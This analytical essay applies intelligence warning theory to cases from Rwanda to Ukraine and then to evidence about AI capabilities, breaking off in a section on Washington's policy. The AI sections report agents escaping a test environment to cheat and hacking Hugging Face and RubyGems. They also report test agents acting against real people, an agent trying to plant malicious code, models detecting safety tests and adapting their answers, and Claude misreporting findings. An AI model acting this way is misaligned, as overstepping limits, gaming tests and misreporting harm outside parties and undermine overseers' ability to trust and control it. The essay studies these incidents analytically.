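Hindsight bias, the tendency to see earlier evidence as clearer once the outcome is known, can also make warnings seem more numerous than they were. A researcher who knows about the genocide in Rwanda will find ominous sentences in many reports from 1993. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) therefore separates signs from warnings. A report that militias are training is a sign, and it becomes a warning only when its writer tells somebody that the training may lead to a massacre.

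*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) applies this distinction to the sources earlier writers had cited as evidence that the world knew what was coming in Rwanda. Most contained no warning, and together they gave a more ambiguous picture than those writers had claimed. The chapter concludes that a lack of persuasive communication was as much of a problem as a lack of will to respond. If this is right, the case for wilful neglect before April 1994 depends on a few documents, such as Dallaire's January report. It does less to excuse what governments did afterwards, because by the time American officials were avoiding the word "genocide", the killing had begun and recognising the danger was no longer the main obstacle.

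Distinguishing signs from warnings can also mislead researchers. A diplomat who knows that his superiors do not want to hear about a massacre may report the militias but leave out the conclusion that one may follow. A researcher would then record a sign but no warning, and would blame the diplomat for poor communication even though his superiors' attitude caused the omission.

### Scoring analysis, process and reception

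Ikani grades analysis, process and political receptivity separately to try to avoid blaming one party for everything. The analysis grade depends on whether anyone understood the threat accurately and in time, and the process grade on whether the warning reached the people who could act. The political grade depends on how receptive those people were. Leaders can do well on it even if they reject a warning, provided they reject it on its merits. Each part gets one of five grades, from full success to complete failure.

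She applied the scheme to three cases using 23 public records, including official inquiries and leaked classified documents. She checked the records against press and scholarly accounts.

| Case | Records | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | 8 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | 9 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
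| Russian annexation of Crimea, 2014 (EU) | 6 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

British officials placed a major public health catastrophe in the top tier of national threats in 2010. According to reports on two exercises in 2016, the country's preparations were inadequate for a severe pandemic. But the planners had influenza in mind. In 2018 they gave pandemic influenza the maximum score of 5 for impact and a new infectious disease only 3. People with influenza are contagious for a shorter time than people with COVID-19 and less often spread the disease without symptoms, and doctors already had drugs they could adapt against it. Ikani therefore rates the analysis a significant failure, although officials had given a general warning ten years before the pandemic.

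She grades the process even lower, because scientists had no structured way of advising ministers and departments had no procedure for sharing data. Ministers worried about the economy and how the public would react to a lockdown. The government's chief scientist noted that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had spoken of letting the virus "rip".

Meyer puts more of the blame on the experts. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, was satisfied to be "heard and understood" and did not press for action. Jonathan Ball, another scientist, wondered afterwards whether some scientists should have gone on television and said that hundreds of thousands of people would die. They had reason to be cautious, because critics had accused the government of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. Meyer thinks a model from Imperial College London made such an impression because it showed ministers how many deaths to expect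 under each policy they were considering. That fits his advice about action, but the model's influence is hard to separate from that of the news from Italy, where hospitals were already overwhelmed.

In the American case, the warning did not reach the people who could act on it. In 2014 Dutch intelligence broke into the network of a Russian hacking group known as Cozy Bear, and into a security camera in its corridor. The Dutch told the US National Security Agency in 2015 that the group was inside the computers of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party nationally. The warning reached an FBI agent, Adrian Hawkins, that summer. He was busy and did not telephone the committee until September, when the switchboard put him through to the help desk. The employee who eventually took his call doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a mild memo. A later and stronger warning,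 that one of the committee's machines was sending data to Russia, did not reach its leaders either. The committee began to cooperate fully only in June 2016. In July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails, days before the party's convention.

The CIA told the White House in August that President Putin had ordered the operation to damage Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump. Senate investigators later found that Obama's officials believed this but, in a highly politicised election year, debated what to do and settled on little. The officials had also treated the hacking and Russia's wider aims as separate problems. Secrecy made matters worse, and in July the Director of National Intelligence was still saying in public that the agencies did not know who was behind the attacks.

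Calling the analysis a full success seems generous. The agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were in a party's computers, but that might have been ordinary spying. The damage came from the publication of what the hackers took, and Ikani gives no evidence that the agencies foresaw this. The grade depends on whether the threat is defined as the break-in or the leak.

Before the annexation of Crimea, the European Union had little intelligence of its own, but its delegation in Moscow warned in October 2013 that Russia might use Crimea to respond if Ukraine signed an agreement with the Union. In January and February 2014 its consulate in Sevastopol reported Russian troop movements. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, had been warning their colleagues for months, but other governments considered them hawks on Russia and discounted their warnings. Italy,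 Germany, Greece and Cyprus, which had close economic ties to Russia, were especially resistant. Even among 905 scholars of international relations polled just beforehand, only 14 per cent thought that Russia would intervene.

Ikani calls the process a near success because the warnings reached the foreign ministers' council. *Warning within EU Institutions and the Ukrainian-Russian Conflict of 2013–2014* (2019), the corresponding chapter of *Warning about War*, is much harsher. It finds that warnings were few and late, that other crises distracted the ministers, and that the Union's new diplomatic service was partly unable and partly unwilling to persuade the European Commission. It concludes that the system as a whole obstructed discussion. Ikani cites the book repeatedly for this case, so the two mostly disagree about how to judge the same facts.

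A prediction made three years earlier gives the harsher verdict some support. In *Worse, Not Better?*, Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011) predicted that the new service might make the Union slower to respond. They expected too many reports, a hierarchy that discouraged junior officials from sending up unwelcome news, and a bottleneck at the top. Part of this seems to have come true in 2014. The test is not independent, because Meyer, De Franco and Otto helped write the prediction and later judged the outcome.

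Ikani's grades help locate a fault, but they are one scholar's judgement, and the categories overlap. For example, the belief that Britain could let the virus spread in a controlled way until enough people were immune counts against both process and politics, though it was at least partly a mistake of analysis. She states that the three cases are illustrations and not meant to be compared, so the table cannot show which kind of fault is most common.

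### The months before Russia invaded Ukraine

The Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a better test of where the fault lies. The warning was clear and reached heads of government directly, so two of the usual explanations hardly apply.

American intelligence agencies identified the probable invasion, its likely timing and the forms it might take, and judged that Putin would make the final decision late. The Biden administration declassified much of this as it went along, and on 18 February Biden said he was convinced Putin had decided to attack. The British government also published warnings. In January it accused Moscow of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and a week before the invasion its Defence Ministry released a map of possible invasion routes.

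The forecast was less accurate about what would follow. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, which gave them less reason to send Ukraine weapons that the Russians might capture.

The French and German governments remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to make a long journey out by land. His officials later maintained that their warnings had gone unheeded, but his presence in Kyiv suggests that the service did not expect an invasion that morning. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, later admitted that he had been reluctant to believe the Americans. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy.

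Ikani traces much of the French and German disbelief to the American record. Washington had been wrong about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier, and the fall of Kabul had surprised it only months before. A French insider recalled that his colleagues thought American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". Iraq was a fair reason for suspicion, since the agencies had exaggerated a danger there. But the Americans had been too optimistic about Afghanistan, so that error gave no reason to think they were being too pessimistic about Ukraine.

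The pattern resembles what happened in Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014. Each time, several European governments faced the same danger and much the same warning, and they reacted according to what they already thought of Russia and of whoever was warning them. This supports what Meyer and his colleagues argue about credibility. It also shows that a warner can do little to improve its credibility at short notice, because the Americans could publish their evidence but could not change their record.

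Ikani counts the American warning as a success, although the war happened, because the administration in Washington believed it and had time to consider its options. The former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who criticised the response in The Cipher Brief points out that governments had planned sanctions but imposed the most important ones only after Russian troops crossed the border. Weapons deliveries and the allies' own military preparations also grew substantially only then.

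As a contrast, he describes his own experience leading a large company's intelligence team. The team forecast the start of the war to within 24 hours, and the company moved its people in time. But the comparison favors the company, which had an easier decision than governments trying to stop the invasion. Moving staff took little money and provoked nobody, so even a moderate probability of war justified it.

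Earlier sanctions probably would not have deterred Putin, because a threatened sanction gives the other side a reason to hold back only until it is imposed. Governments that did not expect an invasion were also unlikely to agree to punish Russia for one. Sending more weapons earlier would probably have helped Ukraine defend itself. It is unclear whether they would have deterred Putin, since he seems to have expected a quick victory, and only evidence from the Russian side could show what would have changed his mind. Sending American troops might have deterred him, but Biden had ruled that out. Europe therefore lost some weeks of preparation because Paris and Berlin did not believe the warnings, but there is no good evidence that it lost a chance of peace.

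### Linking analysts to those who must act

In an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish research organisation, Professor James Wirtz of the US Naval Postgraduate School proposes four ways for governments to narrow the gap between warning and response before a crisis begins.

Like Copple, Wirtz wants military plans to fit the warning that analysts can realistically provide, which may be days rather than weeks. He also wants officials and analysts to agree beforehand on who will receive a warning, who will recognise it as one, and who will act. In December 1941 each reader had left that to the others. To build trust, analysts should explain the limits of their work and officials should explain what they are trying to achieve. Finally, leaders should stop waiting for analysts to predict a specific event. Usually they will learn only that an adversary has moved from its everyday posture to one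 from which it could attack, and by the time the evidence is clear-cut it is generally too late to respond.

The Cipher Brief writer, writing from inside the profession, gives a similar list. He argues that no office is responsible for the step between the analyst's warning and the policymaker's decision. He would assign that step to a named official and have leaders rehearse. He would also protect people who act on a sound warning that turns out to be false, because a leader who acts needlessly is blamed alone, while blame for inaction is spread over many people.

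Neither list is based on a comparison of governments that followed such advice with governments that did not. The case for naming a responsible official is still strong, because doing so takes little effort and the same gap appears in Hawaii in 1941, at the Democratic National Committee in 2015 and in Britain's pandemic planning.

The proposal about trust is more contentious. Sherman Kent, who shaped American intelligence analysis after 1945, held that analysts must be close enough to policy to know what is needed but not so close that they lose their objectivity. An analyst who works beside a minister learns which conclusions he welcomes. If she also follows Meyer's advice to frame warnings around his concerns, she may begin to choose the warnings that are easiest to frame that way. Meyer also finds that successful warners share their recipients' political outlook, which adds to the risk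 because such people are the least likely to question the assumptions on which a surprise depends. Jones and Pinfold suspect that something similar happened in Israel before October 2023. Ikani adds that analysts who try hard to persuade may simplify what they know.

Some scholars would limit analysts' duty to persuade policymakers. Henry Kissinger is supposed to have told an analyst, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Proctor reports that Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, who edited the 16 recent warning cases he reviewed, do not accept that this makes the analyst at fault. They attribute failures to detect and communicate a threat to the intelligence service, and failures to act on a warning to the policymaker. This division protects analysts from pressure to become advocates, but it makes it easy for a service to send an unreadable report and consider its duty done.

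Analysts can carry out most of what Wirtz proposes without knowing which policy a leader prefers. For example, they can tell planners how many days' notice to expect and learn who will act on a warning. The risk comes mainly from working closely with policymakers on strategy, and it took an unexpected form in the months before the invasion of Ukraine. Biden sent the head of the CIA to Moscow to deliver his warning, which is about as close to policy as an intelligence officer can get. The forecast of the invasion was still right, but the French discounted it because American intelligence looked to them like an instrument of American policy.

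## Gradual evidence of AI capability as a warning problem

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 showed that the American warning was right, but no single event is likely to show whether warnings about artificial intelligence are right. AI systems improve from month to month, their developers publish many of the results, and no enemy is waiting to strike on a particular day. Scholars developed the theory of warning by studying wars and terrorist plots, so parts of it may not apply to a danger of this kind.

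### How AI differs from a surprise attack

An attacker hides his preparations, chooses his moment and can call the attack off. Gradual gains in AI capability involve no attacker, so analysts do not have to guess an enemy's intentions, and governments need not worry about provoking one, as Israeli commanders did on the night of 6 October 2023. A correct warning is also less likely to prevent what it predicts and so look false, although companies might slow down because of one. But much of the theory still applies, because it does not depend on an enemy. Wohlstetter found that people notice what they already expect, and George and Holl found that leaders ask for more proof of a danger when believing in it would upset their policy. Believing in a danger from AI would upset the policy of a government that is counting on AI for economic growth.

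There are some attackers, too. States compete over AI and can surprise one another with it. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) also broke into the systems of organisations nobody had told them to attack.

The lack of a date is a bigger problem for the theory, especially for Dahl's case for precise warning, because an ability that improves gradually has no day or target for a spy to discover. A government can usually expect strategic warning at best, so Davis's homeowner, who fits locks without knowing when a burglar will come, is a better model than Nimitz before Midway. Leaders can also delay more easily. In George and Holl's cases, leaders eventually faced a deadline and had to decide, but with AI, waiting may never look much riskier than it did the week before.

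In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about how dangerous the long wait for artificial general intelligence is. The term usually means AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the ambiguous years before it arrives are the most dangerous, because rival states may misjudge each other's progress, and she suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that haste is the danger, because it leads companies and states to cut corners on safety. Kreps's suggestion depends on openness, which competition tends to reduce.

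An attack also shows everyone which earlier reports were signals. With AI, even a threshold that a company defines in advance may not make this clear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The same week, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it.

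If people cannot agree whether the event has happened, they cannot count hits and false alarms, and both alarmists and sceptics can go on thinking they were right. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior security officials and experts. One of them, the retired American general Jack Shanahan, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The old method of choosing indicators in advance is still useful, and probably more necessary than it was against the Soviet army, because there will be no invasion to show analysts they were wrong if they never wrote down what they expected.

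Companies have so far hidden more of the evidence than governments have. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent months inside Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Secrecy had much the same drawback in 1941, when the effort to protect MAGIC, the American decrypts of Japanese diplomatic messages, kept evidence from people who might have used it to give warning.

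Companies also add noise through hype. A state preparing an attack wants its victim to underestimate the danger, but a company may want to exaggerate its product's power to investors and seem harmless to regulators. An analyst therefore cannot correct for the bias by always adjusting in one direction.

Finally, each advance soon seems normal. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes people dismissing arguments about AI on the grounds that companies would "magically" have to obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then obtained it by ordinary means. Egypt's yearly exercises beside the Suez Canal similarly came to seem normal to the Israelis before 1973. Grabo's chronologies are a good defence against this because they let analysts compare today's evidence with that from a fixed date in the past, rather than from last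 month.

### Strategic technological surprise

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, Hoover Institution, May 2026) revises the idea of strategic surprise to cover technology. Under its definition, a technological surprise is strategic if it unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. It must also surprise decision-makers responsible for policy. The surprise need not be intended, because a technology may be so transformative "that the actors matter less, and the impact matters more".

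Such a surprise can come at any point in a technology's life. A discovery may overturn accepted science, as cold fusion would have if it had worked, or an expected invention may arrive early. People may put a familiar device to a new use, as when soldiers in Ukraine dropped grenades from hobby drones. A technology may spread faster than anyone planned, do harm decades later, as asbestos did, or become powerful only in combination with others. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect fewer surprises from inventions themselves, because research is now so open, and more from how people apply them. That seems right for drones but less so for AI, where the leading companies have models that outsiders cannot examine.

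The paper partly acknowledges a weakness in the definition. Whether a surprise counts as strategic depends on whether it warrants a major response, which is "a somewhat discretionary decision" by policymakers. A government could therefore ignore a dangerous development and then claim it had never been strategically surprised.

Their precedent for an invention that arrived early is the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949. They write that it came at least five years before American intelligence expected it, but this exaggerates the error. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) cites a CIA report, issued five days before the test, that gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The test therefore came about four years before the most probable date and less than one year before the earliest.

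The CIA's analysts had judged the Soviet program mostly by its access to uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, and an embargo restricted the equipment for processing it, so they thought the Soviets could run a small pilot reactor at best. But in December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was producing very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers later showed that the calcium was going to a Soviet uranium plant.

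So much pure calcium had no plausible non-nuclear use. It implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the analysts thought Soviet ore could supply. The analysts had to doubt either the calcium figures or their own ore estimate, based on pre-war geological surveys, and they doubted the calcium figures. But the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of. The office that wrote the forecasts was also busy with Germany and Italy, and none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was specifically about the Soviet bomb.

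Little of this was noise in the strict sense. The calcium was a strong signal, but the analysts discounted it because of what they believed about a scarce material. Steury mentions that they also failed to allow for another Soviet advantage, which was that after Hiroshima, Soviet scientists knew for certain that an atomic bomb could work.

Both mistakes have close parallels in the main modern case, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, and it was about as good as OpenAI's o1 from the previous autumn. The release caused a stock market panic in which Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its value, or about $600 billion, in a day. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the release shocked American policymakers because they had assumed that China could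 not produce competitive AI at scale.

That assumption rested largely on another embargo. American export controls had reduced China's access to the most advanced chips, and officials expected this to hold its developers back. DeepSeek's engineers fitted their software closely to the chips they had, an approach programmers had known for decades but neglected while computing power kept getting cheaper. They also knew that a reasoning model was possible. In Stanford HAI's *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025), a collection of comments by the university's professors, the computer scientist Yejin Choi calls o1 a "proof of existence" and says others were bound to find the solution in time once it had appeared.

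Researchers who followed openly published AI work had less reason to be shocked. Christopher Manning, another of the Stanford professors, pointed out that DeepSeek had been releasing models and detailed papers for more than a year. It had put out a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published the training cost of its previous large model in December. He saw R1 as a quick catch-up effort and thought the American companies were at most six months ahead. Policymakers could have read the same papers, but nobody had the job of turning public research into a warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame policymakers' surprise on a failure of imagination and on how seldom officials talked to researchers in universities and industry.

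The paper's claim that R1 did not shock most AI researchers is plausible but thinly supported. The paper cites the Stanford collection, where Manning makes the point directly. But in the same collection Russ Altman, a bioengineer, calls R1 an "unexpected demonstration" that better software could reduce costs so much. Researchers could have expected DeepSeek to catch up and still have been surprised by how cheaply it did so.

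It is also doubtful that R1 altered a strategic domain, which the definition requires. Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* reports that Nvidia's shares soon rose far above their old level, and that American firms still led in chips, model quality and sales. It calls the claim that R1 needed far fewer chips a distortion. Investors had overlooked modest signals for a year and then read too much into one. Policymakers who learn about AI only from such shocks are likely to make both mistakes.

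### Signal and noise in the evidence on AI

A high score on a programming test is a signal that a model can write software, but it is close to noise for anyone asking whether the model will put accountants out of work.

Test scores are the most plentiful evidence. Developers give each new model the same sets of problems, called benchmarks, and compare the results. Once models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, it is saturated, and its scores no longer show whether one model is slightly better than another or much better. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that progress on several measures clearly sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

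METR tries to express AI ability in a more familiar unit, human working time. It times people on a range of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. This length is the model's time horizon. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5.

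In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes a forecast she based on these figures. On 14 January she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March METR had estimated the time horizon of the next Claude model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low, though the true figure for Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to measure it more precisely. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Cotra's forecast was still precise enough that she could tell within weeks it was going wrong.

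Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a steady line on a graph of time horizons can conceal changes in the real rate of progress.

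In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

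Evidence from ordinary work is less impressive than the test scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes there 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both measurements can be accurate, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and most office work does not. The company figures are therefore the better signal for someone worried about unemployment, but benchmarks are more useful for judging the risk of hacking, because a computer can check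 whether a break-in has worked.

Government evaluators have the advantage of not selling anything. The leading example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release. In 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Measuring this gap is unusually useful to policymakers because it gives them a rough idea of how long they have before an ability that only a few companies control becomes available to everyone.

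All these tests are harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newer models often can. Such a model may give the answers that evaluators want. Good behaviour is then likely whether or not the model is safe, so it is only weak evidence of safety. Bad behaviour is still informative, since a model has little reason to fake it. Of the problems in AI testing, this is the closest to deception by an enemy, although it can happen without any person intending it.

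Public tests also reveal little about models that companies have not released. For those, outsiders depend on the companies' own claims and on the few investigators the companies let in. A claim deserves more weight if it is embarrassing to make, if making it requires a sacrifice, or if an outsider has checked it. Anthropic's staff estimate that its internal models make them about twelve times as productive. This is weak evidence because people judge their own productivity badly and the company benefits from a high figure. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, which is much stronger evidence, despite the redactions.

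### The evidence on hacking, 2024 to 2026

Hacking is now the AI capability with the longest public record, and that record shows what a warning analyst could have known at each date.

In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could exploit 15 known security flaws. It exploited 87 per cent of them when given their published descriptions and 7 per cent without. The other models they tested exploited none. A month later Britain's AI Safety Institute reported that leading models could solve simple hacking exercises written for school pupils but struggled with those for university students. An official who read both reports could fairly conclude that AI hacked at the level of a beginner who needed a lot of help.

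By late 2025 that was out of date. The institute reported in December that models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and that one had completed tasks meant for experts. In November, Anthropic had announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. There was still credible evidence on the other side, some of it from Anthropic. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, people had chosen the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found things it had not. Outside experts complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to check its account.

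In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model when its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains that they were apparently trying to cheat, because they thought the test answers might be on the company's servers. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

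Some observers doubted even this. On 23 July Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, passed on a commentary that asked whether the attack was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". The commentary also noted that Hugging Face is an unusually easy target because its business is running other people's untested programs, which still limits what anyone can infer about better-defended companies. The suggestion of a stunt became hard to maintain after the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated and produced a report that Platformer describes as 91 pages long. Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics about AI, agreed in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that it should be a wake-up call,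 although he thought there were many caveats.

Other incidents followed. In August the British AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute stopped its riskiest tests until it had better controls, and resumed most of its work around the end of September. The pause interrupted, for some weeks, one of the best sources of evidence about the danger the tests had revealed. Meanwhile, an Anthropic agent had tried to plant malicious code in publicly available software.

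*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), an opinion article by a former head of the American government's cyber-defence agency, compares the summer of 2026 with the summer before 11 September 2001. It notes that none of the incidents did serious harm, which makes them easy to dismiss. It argues that signs of danger are usually visible, but institutions fail to put them together in a way that prompts action. This is close to the common complaint that nobody connects the dots, which Dahl rejects in the case of terrorism. The complaint is more persuasive for AI, because there is no cell of plotters whose telephone calls would reveal the threat.

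Missing information, which Dahl emphasizes, is still part of the explanation. In September Willison reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May, and that nobody had disclosed it. If the company had announced that attack promptly, the one on Hugging Face would have been the second, and harder to treat as a freak accident. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public learned of serious failures inside OpenAI only because its agents happened to hit an outside company. Receptivity was also limited. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited Congress, the attack did "not really" come up, according to an account Zvi quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*.

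The sceptics' evidence was mostly accurate at each date. In 2024 the models needed help, and in 2025 most of the spies' break-ins failed. But this evidence described how capable AI was at the time, and a policymaker who had to pass a law or protect a hospital network needed to know how capable it would be by the time that work was finished. The record consistently indicated that it would be more capable. A chronology kept since 2024 would have shown this, but someone who judged each report separately could have found a sound reason to dismiss every one.

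The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, because the warnings about hacking came true. Other warnings about AI are still unconfirmed. In the same month as the RubyGems report, Willison's weblog quoted the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who complained that warnings about AI and biological weapons leave too much to the imagination and asked to hear from a biologist. A fair test of trend-watching would have to include unconfirmed dangers like this one and count how often an early rise in capability was not followed by the predicted harm.

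### The case that there is time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made the best-known argument against alarm in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to take decades. They argue that laboratories can improve AI methods quickly, but that it takes longer to build useful products from them and for people and organisations to change how they work. Factory owners waited decades for the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, because people are more cautious. A widely used program for predicting sepsis in hospital patients did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

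They also distrust headline figures on adoption. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but so little that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI is an easier warning problem than Pearl Harbor. Kimmel had no chance to learn from a small raid before the large one. A government that watches a technology spread slowly will see many minor failures before a major one, and can correct its rules after each. It can also wait for better evidence at little risk, so it has good reason to avoid drastic precautions based on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this applied to hacking as well, because defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them.

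Some later evidence supports them. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, but reported that August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), that it had been only somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. Hong's and Naam's results from ordinary work are what we would expect if the essay is right. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces will depend mainly on how well the forces absorb it. Kapoor said in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

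The strongest evidence against them comes from AI research, where adoption has not been slow, because the people who build the models are also their first users. Cotra used METR's report to estimate how much the models are helping Anthropic's researchers. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods, and researchers improve only the methods. If ability is growing twice as fast, she reasons, the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up the methods by some factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor, so the researchers must be doing about four to nine times as much work as before. She raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find.

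Her figure depends on a very simple model, and the doubling comes from an index of benchmark scores, which are highest where answers are easy to check. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster progress on benchmarks does not make hospitals or ministries adopt AI any faster. But it does shorten the time governments have to prepare for each new ability, and their argument implies that there will be time to prepare.

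They also place the delay between the laboratory and the customer, and assume that most of the harm comes afterwards. But the model that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development itself, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. Slow adoption gives no protection against an accident like the Hugging Face attack, and little against criminals, who can download an open-weight model without waiting for an institution to approve it.

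*AI as Normal Technology* has therefore held up better as an account of the economy than as a reason for patience about hacking. The evidence for its claim that institutions learn from small failures is mixed so far. The British institute tightened its controls and resumed most of its testing within about two months of disclosing its incident. But nobody outside OpenAI could learn from the attack on RubyGems until September, four months after it happened and well after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

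## What governments have done with warnings about AI

Governments had been hearing warnings about advanced AI for three years when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system that September. Three years later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

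### Washington from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. It otherwise relied mostly on voluntary commitments and, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), fell short of what many experts had wanted. The Commerce Department also set up a testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

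President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes his administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety efforts, although CAISI went on testing models. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), for months the White House dismissed concerns about AI and national security and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

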